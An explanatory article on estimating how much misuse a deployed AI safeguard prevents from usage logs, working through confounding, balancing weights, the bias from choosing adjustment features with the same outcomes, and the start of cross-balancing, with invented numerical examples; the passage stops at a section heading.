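# Estimating the effect of a deployed AI safeguard from usage logs: cross-fitting when outcome data chose the adjustment features

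## What is the effect of a safeguard, and how can weighted logs estimate it?

Estimating the effect of a deployed AI safeguard from usage logs is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions. A safeguard is a measure that a developer switches on in a live AI system to reduce misuse. It is often a classifier, a model that scores each exchange and blocks the ones it rates as harmful. A usage log records when each account opened, how often its owner writes, what kinds of requests come in, which exchanges a filter stopped, and which ones a reviewer later judged to break the rules. Suppose a developer turns a safeguard on for some accounts but not others, and a few months later wants to use the log to estimate how much misuse the safeguard prevented.

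Comparing misuse between accounts with and without the safeguard usually gives a wrong estimate of its effect, because the developer's reasons for protecting certain accounts tend to be related to misuse. The standard correction is to adjust the comparison for facts on which the groups differ. A log can hold hundreds of such facts, and analysts often choose among them by looking at which accounts went on to misuse the system. They then use the same outcomes to measure the effect, which introduces error. Jin and Zubizarreta (2025), in *Cross-Balancing for Data-Informed Design and Efficient Analysis of Observational Studies*, proposed a way of splitting the data that removes part of this error. Judging their proposal requires knowing exactly what an analyst is trying to estimate and how the ordinary method works without splitting.

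Such estimates are in practical demand. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, recommends classifiers that detect misuse, blocks on unsafe queries and limits on offending users, but notes that few techniques exist for checking whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the overall effectiveness of safeguards as uncertain, partly because shared metrics of how they perform in use are lacking. Usage logs are a natural place to look for evidence because developers already have them.

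### The quantity to estimate

We count an account as misusing the system if reviewers confirm that it violated policy at least once within a fixed period, such as the ninety days after the safeguard went live. A group's misuse rate is the share of its accounts that meet this definition. Accounts are a sensible unit because developers take action against accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. Bans alone would be a poor outcome measure, because Anthropic's figure can include people who broke its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, and the overturned bans show that some bans were mistaken. An analyst therefore needs a separate definition of misuse, and should choose it before looking at any results.

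Now write $T_i = 1$ if account $i$ had the safeguard and $T_i = 0$ if it did not. Each account has two potential outcomes. $Y_i(1)$ is 1 if the account would misuse the system with the safeguard on, and 0 otherwise; $Y_i(0)$ is the same for the safeguard off. The log shows only one of the two for any account. The effect of the safeguard on the protected accounts is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T=1] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=1] - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_0 = \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid T=1].$$

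Statisticians know this as the average treatment effect on the treated. Its first part is the misuse rate of the protected accounts, which anyone can read off the log. The second part, $\theta_0$, is the counterfactual rate: the misuse rate the same accounts would have had without the safeguard. It never happened, so the whole difficulty lies there. (What the safeguard would do if the developer extended it to everybody is a different quantity, and it needs guesses about the unprotected accounts as well.)

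### An invented example

An imaginary developer has 100,000 accounts, and a safeguard protects 40,000 of them. Half of the protected accounts belong to heavy users, compared with a fifth of the 60,000 unprotected accounts, perhaps because the rollout began with the accounts that send the most traffic. Without the safeguard, 2% of heavy users and 0.5% of light users would misuse the system during the period. The safeguard halves both rates. A real analyst would know neither the rates without the safeguard nor its effect, but we set them here to check the estimates against the correct answer. For simplicity, we assume that the counts match the rates exactly.

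| | Protected | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| of whom misuse the system | 200 (1%) | 240 (2%) |
| Light users | 20,000 | 48,000 |
| of whom misuse the system | 50 (0.25%) | 240 (0.5%) |
| Misuse rate of the group | 0.625% | 0.8% |

The safeguard lowered the misuse rate by 0.625 percentage points on the 40,000 accounts that had it. Without it, half of these accounts would have had a misuse rate of 2% and the other half 0.5%, for an overall rate of 1.25%, or 500 accounts. With it, the rate was 0.625%, or 250 accounts. The raw difference is 0.625% minus 0.8%, or −0.175 points, which would correspond to only about 70 accounts where misuse was prevented. It therefore understates the effect by nearly three quarters.

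The missing 0.45 points are the gap between what the two groups would have done with no safeguard anywhere:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=0]}_{-0.175} = \underbrace{\tau}_{-0.625} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid T=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid T=0]}_{+0.45}.$$

The raw comparison is confounded. Heavy users are more likely to have the safeguard and also more likely to misuse the system, so the comparison mixes the effect of the safeguard with the effect of having more heavy users among the protected accounts. With this mix of accounts, any safeguard that prevented less than 36% of misuse would appear to increase it.

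In real deployments, the link can be much stronger than that. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes enhanced safety filters, which make the company's detection models more sensitive. Anthropic may temporarily apply these filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and may remove them after a period with few or no violations. Comparing those users with everyone else will probably make the filters look like a cause of misuse.

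### When the log can answer the question

An analyst can recover $\theta_0$ from the log only under the same assumptions that researchers in medicine and economics rely on when nobody has run an experiment.

The first is that there is no interference: an account's outcome depends on its own protection and not on the protection of other accounts. *Causal Inference* (2025), a survey of the field's frameworks, gives vaccines as the familiar counterexample, since a person's risk of infection also depends on whether the neighbours have had theirs. "Protected" must also mean one well-defined thing. If the developer changed the blocking threshold halfway through the period, there would be two safeguards under one name. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, lists the two requirements separately and notes that together they make up the "stable unit treatment value assumption", or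 SUTVA. In symbols they allow one to write

$$Y_i = T_i\,Y_i(1) + (1 - T_i)\,Y_i(0),$$

so that the outcome in the log is the potential outcome that goes with the account's own status.

Next comes the assumption of no unmeasured confounding,

$$T \perp\!\!\!\perp \{Y(0), Y(1)\} \mid X,$$

where $X$ stands for the adjustment features, facts about an account that were already settled when the safeguard went live. In words: among accounts with the same features, protection is as good as random. For the effect on protected accounts it is enough that this holds for $Y(0)$, because the log already contains $Y(1)$ for every one of them. In the example the assumption is true by construction, with heavy or light use as the only feature. In a real log nobody can verify it, since it concerns outcomes that never occurred.

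The last assumption is overlap. Let $e(x) = \mathbb{P}(T=1 \mid X=x)$ be the propensity score, the probability that an account with features $x$ is protected. Shen, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forest Kernel Balancing Weights* that the effect on the treated requires only that $e(x) < 1$ for every $x$, so no kind of account may be protected with certainty. The example meets this condition, because 20,000 of the 32,000 heavy users are protected, a propensity score of 0.625, and 20,000 of the 68,000 light users are, a score of about 0.294. If the developer had protected every heavy user, the log would contain no unprotected heavy users, and reweighting could not make up for their absence. Real usage logs can violate any of these assumptions, and the methods below do not correct for that.

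### From assumptions to weights

*The prognostic analogue of the propensity score* (Hansen, 2008) introduced the prognostic score, which here is the expected outcome without the safeguard given the features, $m_0(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X = x]$. In the example, it is 2% for a heavy user and 0.5% for a light one. The prognostic score condenses all the information the features contain about misuse, just as the propensity score does for protection.

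Either of them leads to the counterfactual rate:

$$\theta_0 = \mathbb{E}[m_0(X) \mid T=1] = \mathbb{E}[w^*(X)\,Y \mid T=0], \qquad w^*(x) = \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of accounts that have the safeguard, 0.4 in the example. To use the first expression for $\theta_0$, we learn from the unprotected accounts how misuse depends on the features, then average the predictions over the protected accounts. To use the second, we weight the observed outcomes of the unprotected accounts. Heavy users have odds of protection of 0.625 to 0.375, or 1.667, which we multiply by 60,000/40,000 to get a weight of 2.5. The same calculation gives light users a weight of 0.625. The 240 heavy users and 240 light users who misused the system without the safeguard then count as 600 and 150, for a weighted misuse rate of 750/60,000, or 1.25%. Subtracting this from the protected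 accounts' rate of 0.625% gives the true effect of −0.625 points.

The propensity score here took two divisions to compute, but with many features an analyst has to estimate it with a model, and the weights can then become erratic. *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues, 2021), a review of weighting methods, illustrates this for weights of the form $1/e(x)$. Suppose two units each have a 5% chance of treatment, but the model estimates 1% for one and 9% for the other. Each estimate is off by four percentage points, yet the first unit gets nine times the weight of the second. For the weights $w^*$, the problem arises with propensity scores near 1. Two accounts with a 95% chance of protection, estimated at 91% and 99%, would get odds of about 10 and 99. Such accounts most resemble the protected group, so the analyst can't just drop them.

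A second drawback, perhaps more annoying in practice, is that weights from a fitted propensity model may not make the groups alike in the data at hand. Analysts check, find that some feature still differs between the groups, refit the model and check again.

### Balancing weights

One can instead demand the balance directly and let a computer find the weights. Zubizarreta (2015), in *Stable Weights that Balance Covariates for Estimation With Incomplete Outcome Data*, proposed looking for the weights of smallest variance that balance the features to within limits the researcher sets beforehand. For the counterfactual rate the programme is

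$$\min_{w} \sum_{i:\,T_i=0} w_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left| \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,T_i=0} w_i\,\phi_k(X_i) - \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,T_i=1} \phi_k(X_i) \right| \le \delta_k \ \text{ for each } k, \qquad \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,T_i=0} w_i = 1.$$

$n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of unprotected and protected accounts. The $\phi_k$ are the features to balance, which may be raw facts from the log or functions of them, such as squares and products. The tolerance $\delta_k$ is the largest gap the analyst will accept between the weighted average of $\phi_k$ among unprotected accounts and its unweighted average among protected ones. Because the weights must average one, minimising their sum of squares makes them as even as the balance conditions allow. The programme does not include outcomes.

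In the example, let $\phi$ be 1 for a heavy user and 0 for a light user, and set the tolerance to zero. Replacing the weights within either group by their average preserves both conditions and lowers the sum of squares unless the weights are already equal. The solution therefore gives every heavy user the same weight $a$ and every light user the same weight $b$. The balance condition becomes $0.2a = 0.5$ and the averaging condition becomes $0.2a + 0.8b = 1$, so $a = 2.5$ and $b = 0.625$.

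These are the same weights that the propensity score gave, though nobody estimated a propensity score. *Minimal Dispersion Approximately Balancing Weights* (Wang and Zubizarreta, 2017) proves that solving a programme of this kind amounts to fitting a model of the inverse propensity score, with a penalty set by the tolerances. When the programme minimises the variance, the implied weight is a linear function of the features, which in the example is $0.625 + 1.875\,\phi$. The choice of features therefore determines both what the weights balance and which models of protection they can express.

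Uneven weights cost precision. The usual measure of the cost is the effective sample size, which goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish and which *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) describes as the number of units that effectively contribute to a weighted sample:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{60{,}000^2}{12{,}000 \times 2.5^2 + 48{,}000 \times 0.625^2} = 38{,}400.$$

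The 60,000 unprotected accounts carry about as much information as 38,400 equally weighted ones would. *weightflow* (2026), a paper on survey-weighting software, writes the same quantity as $n/(1 + CV^2)$, where $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, 0.75 in this example. The formula assumes that all outcomes are equally noisy, but heavy users' outcomes vary about four times as much as light users', and heavy users have the large weights, so 38,400 is somewhat too high.

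Ordinary regression would also reduce the effective sample size, because it weights the data too, only less visibly. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* illustrates this with a dataset in which one common form of regression adjustment reduced the control group's effective sample size to 48% of its original size.

A looser tolerance makes the estimate slightly more precise. Suppose the analyst accepts a gap of two percentage points in the share of heavy users. The weighted share is then 48% instead of 50%, with weights of 2.4 for heavy users and 0.65 for the rest, and the effective sample size rises to about 40,300. The estimated counterfactual rate is 1.22% instead of 1.25%. Exact balance is better in this case, because the looser rule reduces the standard deviation of the random error only from about 0.066 points to 0.064 and adds 0.03 points of bias. Approximate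 balance can be better when some kinds of account are almost all protected and exact balance forces huge weights on the few exceptions. In four empirical studies, Wang and Zubizarreta found that approximate balance could cut the overall error of the estimate by as much as half compared with exact balance, and that it did best where overlap was poor. There may also be no set of weights that achieves exact balance.

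### Where the error comes from

How wrong can such an estimate be? Write each unprotected account's outcome as its prognostic score plus a remainder, $Y_i = m_0(X_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero among accounts with the same features. Substitute this into the weighted average $\hat\theta_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{T_i=0} w_i Y_i$ and compare it with the average prognostic score of the protected accounts:

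$$\hat\theta_0 - \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,T_i=1} m_0(X_i) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,T_i=0} w_i\, m_0(X_i) - \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,T_i=1} m_0(X_i)}_{\text{imbalance in the prognostic score}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,T_i=0} w_i\, \varepsilon_i}_{\text{weighted noise}}.$$

Shen and colleagues use this split, and *Covariate balancing using the integral probability metric for causal inference* (2023) derives a fuller version for the effect on the treated. The fuller version adds a term for the chance difference between the accounts in the log and the population they come from. That term averages zero and doesn't depend on the weights. If the weights are chosen without using the outcomes, the noise also averages zero, so any systematic error is imbalance in the prognostic score.

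Imbalance in a feature does not by itself harm the estimate. We can see how much this matters by adding a second feature, region, to the invented accounts. The region where the rollout started has 60% of the protected accounts and 30% of the unprotected ones. Region has no connection with how heavily people use the system or whether they misuse it. The analyst can now balance region, heavy use, both or neither, with zero tolerance.

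| Features balanced | Estimated counterfactual rate | Imbalance in prognostic score (points) | Standard deviation of noise (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | −0.45 | 0.036 | 60,000 |
| Region | 0.8% | −0.45 | 0.043 | 42,000 |
| Heavy use | 1.25% | 0 | 0.066 | 38,400 |
| Both | 1.25% | 0 | 0.070 | 30,100 |

Balancing region alone would produce a perfect balance table, but it would reduce the effective sample by 18,000 accounts and leave the wrong estimate unchanged. The bias is about ten times the noise. Collecting ten times as many accounts would cut the noise by a factor of about three but leave the −0.45 points unchanged, so the wrong estimate would look more precise. Balancing region as well as heavy use adds no bias, but it reduces the effective sample by about a fifth.

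*Data adaptive covariate balancing for causal effect estimation for high dimensional data* (2025) makes the same point more generally, for the average effect over a whole population. In its error formula, bias comes from imbalance in features related to the outcome, whether or not they are also related to treatment, and not from imbalance in features related only to treatment. Avoiding bias therefore depends on choosing features that can together reproduce the prognostic score, which is unknown.

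### Why analysts let the outcome choose

Balancing every feature that might matter can require too many conditions. A log with 300 features per account has 44,850 products of two different features, even before counting squares, thresholds or time trends. Any of these could matter. For example, heavy use might predict misuse only on new accounts. Each extra condition tends to make the weights more uneven, as region did, and eventually no set of weights satisfies them all. Wang and Zubizarreta prove a bound on the loss from balancing more than necessary when the tolerances are above zero. But the tolerances must be loose enough for all the conditions to be met together, and the analyst needs a tight tolerance on heavy use. Shen and colleagues describe the aim as a set of features rich enough to represent the prognostic score and small enough that good balance remains possible in a finite sample.

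Analysts traditionally rely on expert judgement to find such a set. People who investigate abuse for a living could probably name a dozen warning signs, and analysts should ask them. But experts may miss combinations that matter, and misuse changes. The log records which features go with misuse among accounts that had no safeguard. Using outcomes to choose the features is attractive because imbalance between the groups matters only to the extent that it makes their expected misuse differ, and outcomes are the only data that show what expected misuse depends on.

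Jin and Zubizarreta distinguish two ways of using outcome data to choose what to balance. The analyst can train a prediction model on the unprotected accounts and balance its output, an estimated prognostic score, as a single feature. Or the analyst can run a variable-selection method on the long list of candidate features and balance the few raw features it keeps, which has the advantage that a colleague can read the selected features and object to them. Shen and colleagues take an approach between these two, growing a random forest, a collection of decision trees that predict the outcome. They treat two units as similar when the trees often sort them into the same final group, then balance features that summarise this similarity.

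Only 480 of the 60,000 unprotected accounts in the example misused the system, and the analysis would now use the same 480 both to choose the features and to estimate the counterfactual rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive their version of the error formula for weights that may depend on the features and on who was treated, but not on the outcomes. If the weights also depend on the outcomes, the noise is no longer guaranteed to average zero.

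## Why does choosing features with the same outcomes distort the estimate?

In the invented example, an unprotected heavy user has a 2% chance of misusing the system, so the noise $\varepsilon_i$ in that account's outcome is 0.98 if the account misuses it and −0.02 if it doesn't. When we use outcomes to choose which features to balance, accounts that happened to misuse the system can get larger weights than similar accounts that did not. The weighted misuse rate is then too high, even if the groups look well balanced. This problem is called outcome reuse, or double dipping.

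When Hansen introduced the prognostic score, he showed that comparisons based on the true score are as valid as comparisons that use all the features. But analysts have to estimate the score, and in a passage that Jin and Zubizarreta quote, he warned that "same-sample estimation of the prognostic score tends to make inference less reliable". Aikens, Greaves and Baiocchi (2019), in *A Pilot Design for Observational Studies*, explain that this happens because the model overfits the control group, which may bias the estimated effect. Researchers still build weights on such scores. For example, *MEC-Cox* (2026) weights patients from outside a clinical trial so that their expected outcome without treatment matches that of the trial's treated patients.

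### A risk score that has absorbed some noise

A simple model shows how large the distortion can get. The analyst trains a prediction model on the unprotected accounts and balances its output $\hat m$ as the only feature. Assume that the model is excellent. For protected accounts, whose outcomes it never saw, it returns the true prognostic score. For unprotected accounts, whose outcomes it trained on, it returns the true score plus a small fraction $a$ of the account's own noise:

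$$\hat m_i = \begin{cases} m_0(X_i) + a\,\varepsilon_i & \text{if } T_i = 0,\\ m_0(X_i) & \text{if } T_i = 1.\end{cases}$$

A random forest can behave roughly like this. Suppose each tree sorts the accounts into groups of 100 and predicts the misuse rate of the group. An account's own outcome then makes up 1% of its prediction in every tree, and so 1% of the forest's average. The other 99 members of its group change from tree to tree, so their noise largely cancels. That gives $a = 0.01$. (Forests usually leave each account out of some trees, which lowers the figure a little.)

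Now for the weights. With one feature and exact balance, the minimum-variance weights are a linear function of that feature:

$$w_i = 1 + \lambda\,(\hat m_i - \bar m), \qquad \lambda = \frac{D}{V + a^2 s^2}.$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average learned score of the unprotected accounts, and $D$ is the gap in average prognostic score between the two groups, protected minus unprotected. $V$ is the variance of the true score among unprotected accounts, and $s^2$ is the average variance of their noise. The slope $\lambda$ is the gap that the weights must close, divided by the variance of the learned score. That variance comes partly from the true score and partly from the absorbed noise.

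In a large sample the weighted misuse rate is the plain misuse rate of the unprotected accounts, $\bar Y_0$, plus $\lambda$ times the covariance between the learned score and the outcome. Both contain the true score, which contributes $V$ to the covariance. Both also contain the account's noise, which contributes $a s^2$. So

$$\hat\theta_0 \approx \bar Y_0 + D\,\frac{V + a s^2}{V + a^2 s^2}.$$

The correct answer is $\bar Y_0 + D$. Subtracting it leaves

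$$\text{error} = D\,\frac{a(1-a)\,s^2}{V + a^2 s^2}.$$

In the invented example, $D$ is 0.45 percentage points, $V$ is 0.000036 and $s^2$ is 0.0079. With $a = 0.01$, the fraction is about 2.1, so the error is 0.96 points. The analyst would estimate the counterfactual rate as 2.21% instead of 1.25% and conclude that the safeguard prevented 72% of misuse (about 630 accounts), when it prevented half (about 250). Making no adjustment would produce a smaller error of 0.45 points.

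How can 1% of the noise do this? The weights show where the error comes from.

| Unprotected accounts | Number | Weight with the true score | Weight with the learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, misused the system | 240 | 2.5 | 3.67 |
| Heavy, did not | 11,760 | 2.5 | 2.44 |
| Light, misused the system | 240 | 0.625 | 1.85 |
| Light, did not | 47,760 | 0.625 | 0.63 |

Misusing the system raises an account's learned score by one percentage point, which is two thirds of the 1.5-point difference between heavy and light users' true scores. The weighting programme therefore treats a light user who misused the system as someone two thirds of the way to being a heavy user. This adds about 1.2 to the weight of each account that misused the system, so the 480 of them now count as 1,324 accounts instead of 750.

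The usual diagnostics would not detect this. The learned score balances exactly, and heavy users make up 49.4% of the weighted group, against a target of 50%. The effective sample size is about 38,700, slightly better than the 38,400 with the correct weights. Of the two sources of error introduced earlier, imbalance in the true prognostic score contributes only −0.01 points, and weighted noise contributes +0.97.

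Overfitting distorts the estimate only when the model overfits accounts that are also used in the estimate. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) describes a design in which researchers train the prognostic model on patients from earlier trials. If the model overfits those patients, it predicts less well in the new trial and so improves precision less. But it does not bias the estimate or raise the false positive rate, because the noise it fitted came from patients outside the new trial.

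### Which way the error goes, and when it is large

The error has the same sign as $D$. In the example the protected accounts are riskier, so the analyst overestimates the counterfactual rate and credits the safeguard with preventing misuse that would never have happened. A positive $D$ is probably more common, since developers tend to put safeguards where they expect misuse. If the developer had started with its safest customers, $D$ would be negative and the safeguard would look less effective than it is.

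If $D$ is zero, there is no gap to close, so the weights all stay at one and the error disappears. Randomisation makes $D$ zero on average, which helps explain why trials can use scores fitted on their own patients. *"Within-trial" prognostic score adjustment is targeted maximum likelihood estimation* (2025) shows that this practice is valid in a randomised trial, but still recommends fitting the model so that no patient's outcome is used to compute that patient's own score.

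The number of accounts does not appear in the formula, so a larger log does not reduce the error if $a$ stays the same. Whether $a$ falls as the log grows depends on how the analyst sets up the model. If the forest keeps sorting accounts into groups of 100, $a$ stays at 0.01 however large the log is. Groups of ten would give an error of 2.8 points. Groups of 1,000 would lower $a$ to 0.001 and the error to 0.10 points, but larger groups combine accounts that really differ.

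The distortion is worse when outcomes are rare. For an event with a small probability, the noise variance is roughly equal to the probability, while the variance of the true score shrinks with the probability's square. Dividing all the misuse rates by ten therefore makes the noise variance about ten times larger relative to the variance of the true score. In the next table, $a$ stays at 0.01 and the safeguard halves misuse, and only the misuse rate changes.

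| Misuse without the safeguard (heavy, light) | True counterfactual rate | Estimated counterfactual rate | Apparent share of misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 5% | 12.5% | 13.4% | 53% |
| 2%, 0.5% | 1.25% | 2.21% | 72% |
| 0.2%, 0.05% | 0.125% | 0.93% | 93% |

A safeguard against a very rare kind of misuse could look almost perfect for this reason alone.

*Controlling Confounding in a Study of Oral Anticoagulants* measures a related effect in disease risk scores, the drug safety term for prognostic scores. When the researchers rebuilt their scores on smaller groups of past patients, the scores' "optimism", the amount by which a model looks better on its training data than it really is, fell steadily as the number of events per variable rose. An analyst who fits a model with 300 features to the invented log has only 480 events to work with, or 1.6 per feature, because most of the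 60,000 accounts had no event.

### Why ordinary least squares escapes

Ordinary least squares also absorbs noise, yet it does not produce this error when the analyst fixes the features in advance. Suppose the learned score is the fitted value from a regression of misuse on a fixed list of features, with an intercept. By construction, least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with the fitted values. The covariance between score and outcome therefore equals the variance of the score, and the weighted misuse rate becomes

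$$\hat\theta_0 = \bar Y_0 + \frac{\bar m_1 - \bar m}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat m)}\,\operatorname{Cov}(\hat m, Y) = \bar Y_0 + \bar m_1 - \bar m = \bar m_1,$$

where $\bar m_1$ is the average fitted score of the protected accounts. The last step holds because a regression with an intercept reproduces the average outcome of the accounts it was fitted on, so $\bar m = \bar Y_0$. The result is the ordinary regression prediction for the protected group, which is unbiased if the true prognostic score is linear in the listed features.

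Although the weights on the single score depend on outcomes, the estimate is the same one an analyst would get by balancing every feature on the list exactly, without looking at any outcomes.

Least squares differs from the forest in how much noise from the other accounts enters the learned score. If that noise adds a variance $b$ to the score, the numerator of the error formula becomes $a(1-a)s^2 - b$ and the denominator increases by $b$. In the forest, $b$ is close to zero. In least squares with equally noisy outcomes, $b$ equals $a(1-a)s^2$ on average, so the numerator is zero on average. Methods that average over many models or shrink their predictions towards the mean generally lack this cancellation, and people usually choose these methods when a log has hundreds of features.

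Least squares loses precision as the number of coefficients approaches the number of accounts. An account's leverage is the share of its own noise that ends up in its fitted value, and the leverages add up to the number of coefficients. With 300 features and 60,000 accounts, the average leverage is 0.5%. Adding all 44,850 products of two features raises it to 75%, and the estimate, though still unbiased, would be far too imprecise to use. The cancellation also fails if the analyst does anything with the score other than balance its average, such as using it to divide accounts into groups.

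### Evidence from randomised experiments

Economists have studied that last case closely. Policymakers often ask whether a programme helps the people who would do worst without it. To answer, researchers regress the outcome on background characteristics in the control group, use the fitted model to predict everyone's outcome without treatment, divide people into low, middle and high groups by prediction, and estimate the effect within each group. *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) shows that this can substantially bias the estimates, even though treatment was assigned at random.

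Here too, the regression absorbs noise. A control participant with an unusually bad outcome pulls the regression down at that point, so their prediction is too low and they may be placed in the low group. This does not happen to a treated participant with equally bad luck, because the regression was not fitted to that outcome. The low group therefore ends up with too many unlucky controls, which makes the treatment look better than it is. The bias is reversed in the high group, which ends up with too many lucky controls.

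In the 2013 working-paper version, Abadie and colleagues tried this on the National JTPA Study, a randomised evaluation of a US job-training programme from the late 1980s. Their sample had 1,681 men who were offered services and 849 who were not. The outcome was earnings over the following 30 months, which the offer raised by $1,516 on average. They then split the men into thirds in four ways.

| How they sorted the men | Effect, low third | Effect, middle third | Effect, high third |
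|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction fitted on all the controls | $2,380* | −$719 | $2,397 |
| Leave-one-out prediction | $574 | $35 | $3,647* |
| Repeated split samples | $789 | $254 | $3,569* |
| Earnings before the experiment | $1,279 | −$68 | $3,972* |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

The first row suggests that training clearly helped the men with the poorest prospects, but the other three suggest that it mainly helped those with the best. In leave-one-out prediction, the researcher drops each control participant from the regression that predicts his own outcome. This doesn't require 849 regressions, because the prediction without participant $i$ is the ordinary prediction minus $\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}$ times his residual, where $h_i$ is his leverage. In repeated splitting, the researcher fits the regression on a random half of the controls, estimates the effects with the other half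 and the treated men, and averages the results over many random splits, here 100. The last row is a useful check because it sorts the men by a fact settled before the experiment instead of a fitted prediction. It agrees with the two corrected methods on who benefited.

The true effects are unknown in real data, so Abadie and colleagues also simulated 10,000 experiments that resembled the JTPA study but had no treatment effect. The usual method still estimated an average effect of about +$1,020 in the low third and −$1,080 in the high third. A test that should have raised false alarms 5% of the time raised them 15% of the time in the low third. Leave-one-out prediction cut the bias to less than $100, and repeated splitting cut it to about $20 or less.

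A single split also removed the bias, but it wasted data. Its typical total error in the low third was about $1,500, no better than the biased method's. Repeated splitting reduced that error to about $1,030. An analyst who sets aside half of a log for learning therefore has good reason to use that half in the estimate too, as cross-fitting does.

The second dataset came from Tennessee's Project STAR, which randomly assigned kindergarten pupils to small or regular classes. The sample had 3,764 pupils in 79 schools. Small classes raised maths scores by 0.17 standard deviations on average. For the third of pupils with the highest predicted scores, the usual method showed a statistically significant loss of 0.13. The corrected estimates for this group were about −0.05 and not significant, so there was little evidence that small classes harmed these pupils. All the methods showed clear benefits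 for the other two thirds.

With ordinary regression and a fixed list of characteristics, this bias shrinks as the sample grows, because each participant's leverage falls. In simulated data with 40 predictors and an outcome with a standard deviation of 10, the bias in the low group was 4.1 with 200 participants, 0.8 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 5,000. When most of the predictors explained little of the outcome, which is more like a usage log, the bias was 6.9, 2.6 and 0.8 at the same sample sizes.

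Leave-one-out prediction can also fail. Without school, the STAR regression has only three yes-or-no characteristics, so its prediction can take just eight values. The regression then hardly overfits, and the usual method works well. But many pupils sit exactly on the boundary between two groups. Leaving out a pupil's own score moves the prediction across that boundary in a direction that depends on the score, which creates a large bias. A log with a handful of coarse account categories could have the same problem.

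These experiments concern effects in subgroups, and randomisation protects their estimates of the overall average effect from this distortion. A safeguard rollout is not randomised, so its $D$ is not zero and the absorbed noise can distort the estimate of the overall effect as well. Abadie and colleagues note that biases of similar size may arise in observational studies.

### Selecting features from a fixed list

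Many analysts balance a few raw features instead of a learned score, and use outcomes only to choose those features from a long list. A raw feature such as account age contains no outcomes, so an account's weight can't absorb the noise in that account's own outcome in the way described above. Outcomes still affect the weights through the choice of features.

Suppose an analyst keeps a feature if its regression coefficient differs significantly from zero at the 5% level, meaning the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A feature whose true coefficient is one standard error passes only about 17% of the time, when chance has pushed the estimate up, and the estimates that pass average 2.5 times the true value. If the true coefficient is two standard errors, the feature passes about half the time and the average falls to 1.4 times the true value. This tendency for selected estimates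 to be too large on average is called the winner's curse.

Cancer researchers encounter this distortion when they search for the tumour-marker cut-off that best separates patients who do well from those who do badly. In *A Simple, Test-Based Method to Control the Overestimation Bias*, the associations at the chosen cut-offs were, on average, stronger in the patients used for the search than in a separate test set. For markers associated with lower risk, the hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in two groups, was typically about 17% lower in the search patients than in the test set.

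Balancing weights contain no coefficients, so it may seem that they avoid the curse. They don't, if the analyst uses the same accounts throughout. Balancing an additional feature exactly, when it is uncorrelated with the others, shifts the estimated counterfactual rate by

$$\Delta_k\,\hat\beta_k,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the gap in the feature's average between protected and unprotected accounts and $\hat\beta_k$ is the feature's least-squares coefficient among the unprotected ones. If the feature earned its place because $\hat\beta_k$ came out large by chance, the estimate inherits the exaggeration.

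Choosing features with the same outcomes can add variance or bias, depending on the selection rule. Suppose the invented log has 300 extra features that are unrelated to misuse, heavy use or each other, and each averages 0.2 standard deviations higher among protected accounts. The analyst balances heavy use and any extra feature that passes the 5% test. About 15 pass by chance. Some of their coefficients are positive and some negative, so the resulting shifts in the estimate average zero and there is no bias.

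The shifts do add variance, however. Their standard deviation is about 0.066 points, whereas 15 features chosen without looking at outcomes would produce shifts with a standard deviation of only 0.028 points. An analyst who treats the 15 features as if they had been chosen that way will use the smaller figure, and the nominal 95% interval will contain the true rate only about 87% of the time.

Bias appears when the rule favours one direction. Imagine that the analyst is looking for warning signs and keeps only features that go with more misuse. About seven or eight of the 300 pass by luck, now all with positive coefficients. Each is also more common among protected accounts, so each pushes the counterfactual rate up, by about 0.017 points. Together they raise it from 1.25% to 1.38%, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate barely more than half the time. A larger log would reduce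 the bias, but it would narrow the interval at the same pace, so the coverage would not improve. (Selection can also bias the estimate by missing features that matter, which is a separate problem.)

This search is easy to do without noticing, because it doesn't require a flexible model or even a formal test. If an investigator reads through the accounts that misused the system, notes what they have in common and passes the list to the analyst, the investigator has applied the one-directional rule. The list may well be good, but the features that are on it by chance will all have coefficients of the same sign in the accounts the investigator read. In other accounts, those coefficients would be positive about as often as negative, so balancing the same list there would shift the estimate by zero on average and give an interval of the right width.

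## How does cross-balancing work, step by step?

Cross-balancing splits the accounts into two halves. It uses the outcomes in one half to choose features, then uses those features to compute weights for the other half. Finally, it swaps the halves and repeats these steps, so every account's outcome contributes to both the choice of features and the estimate.

### Where the idea comes from

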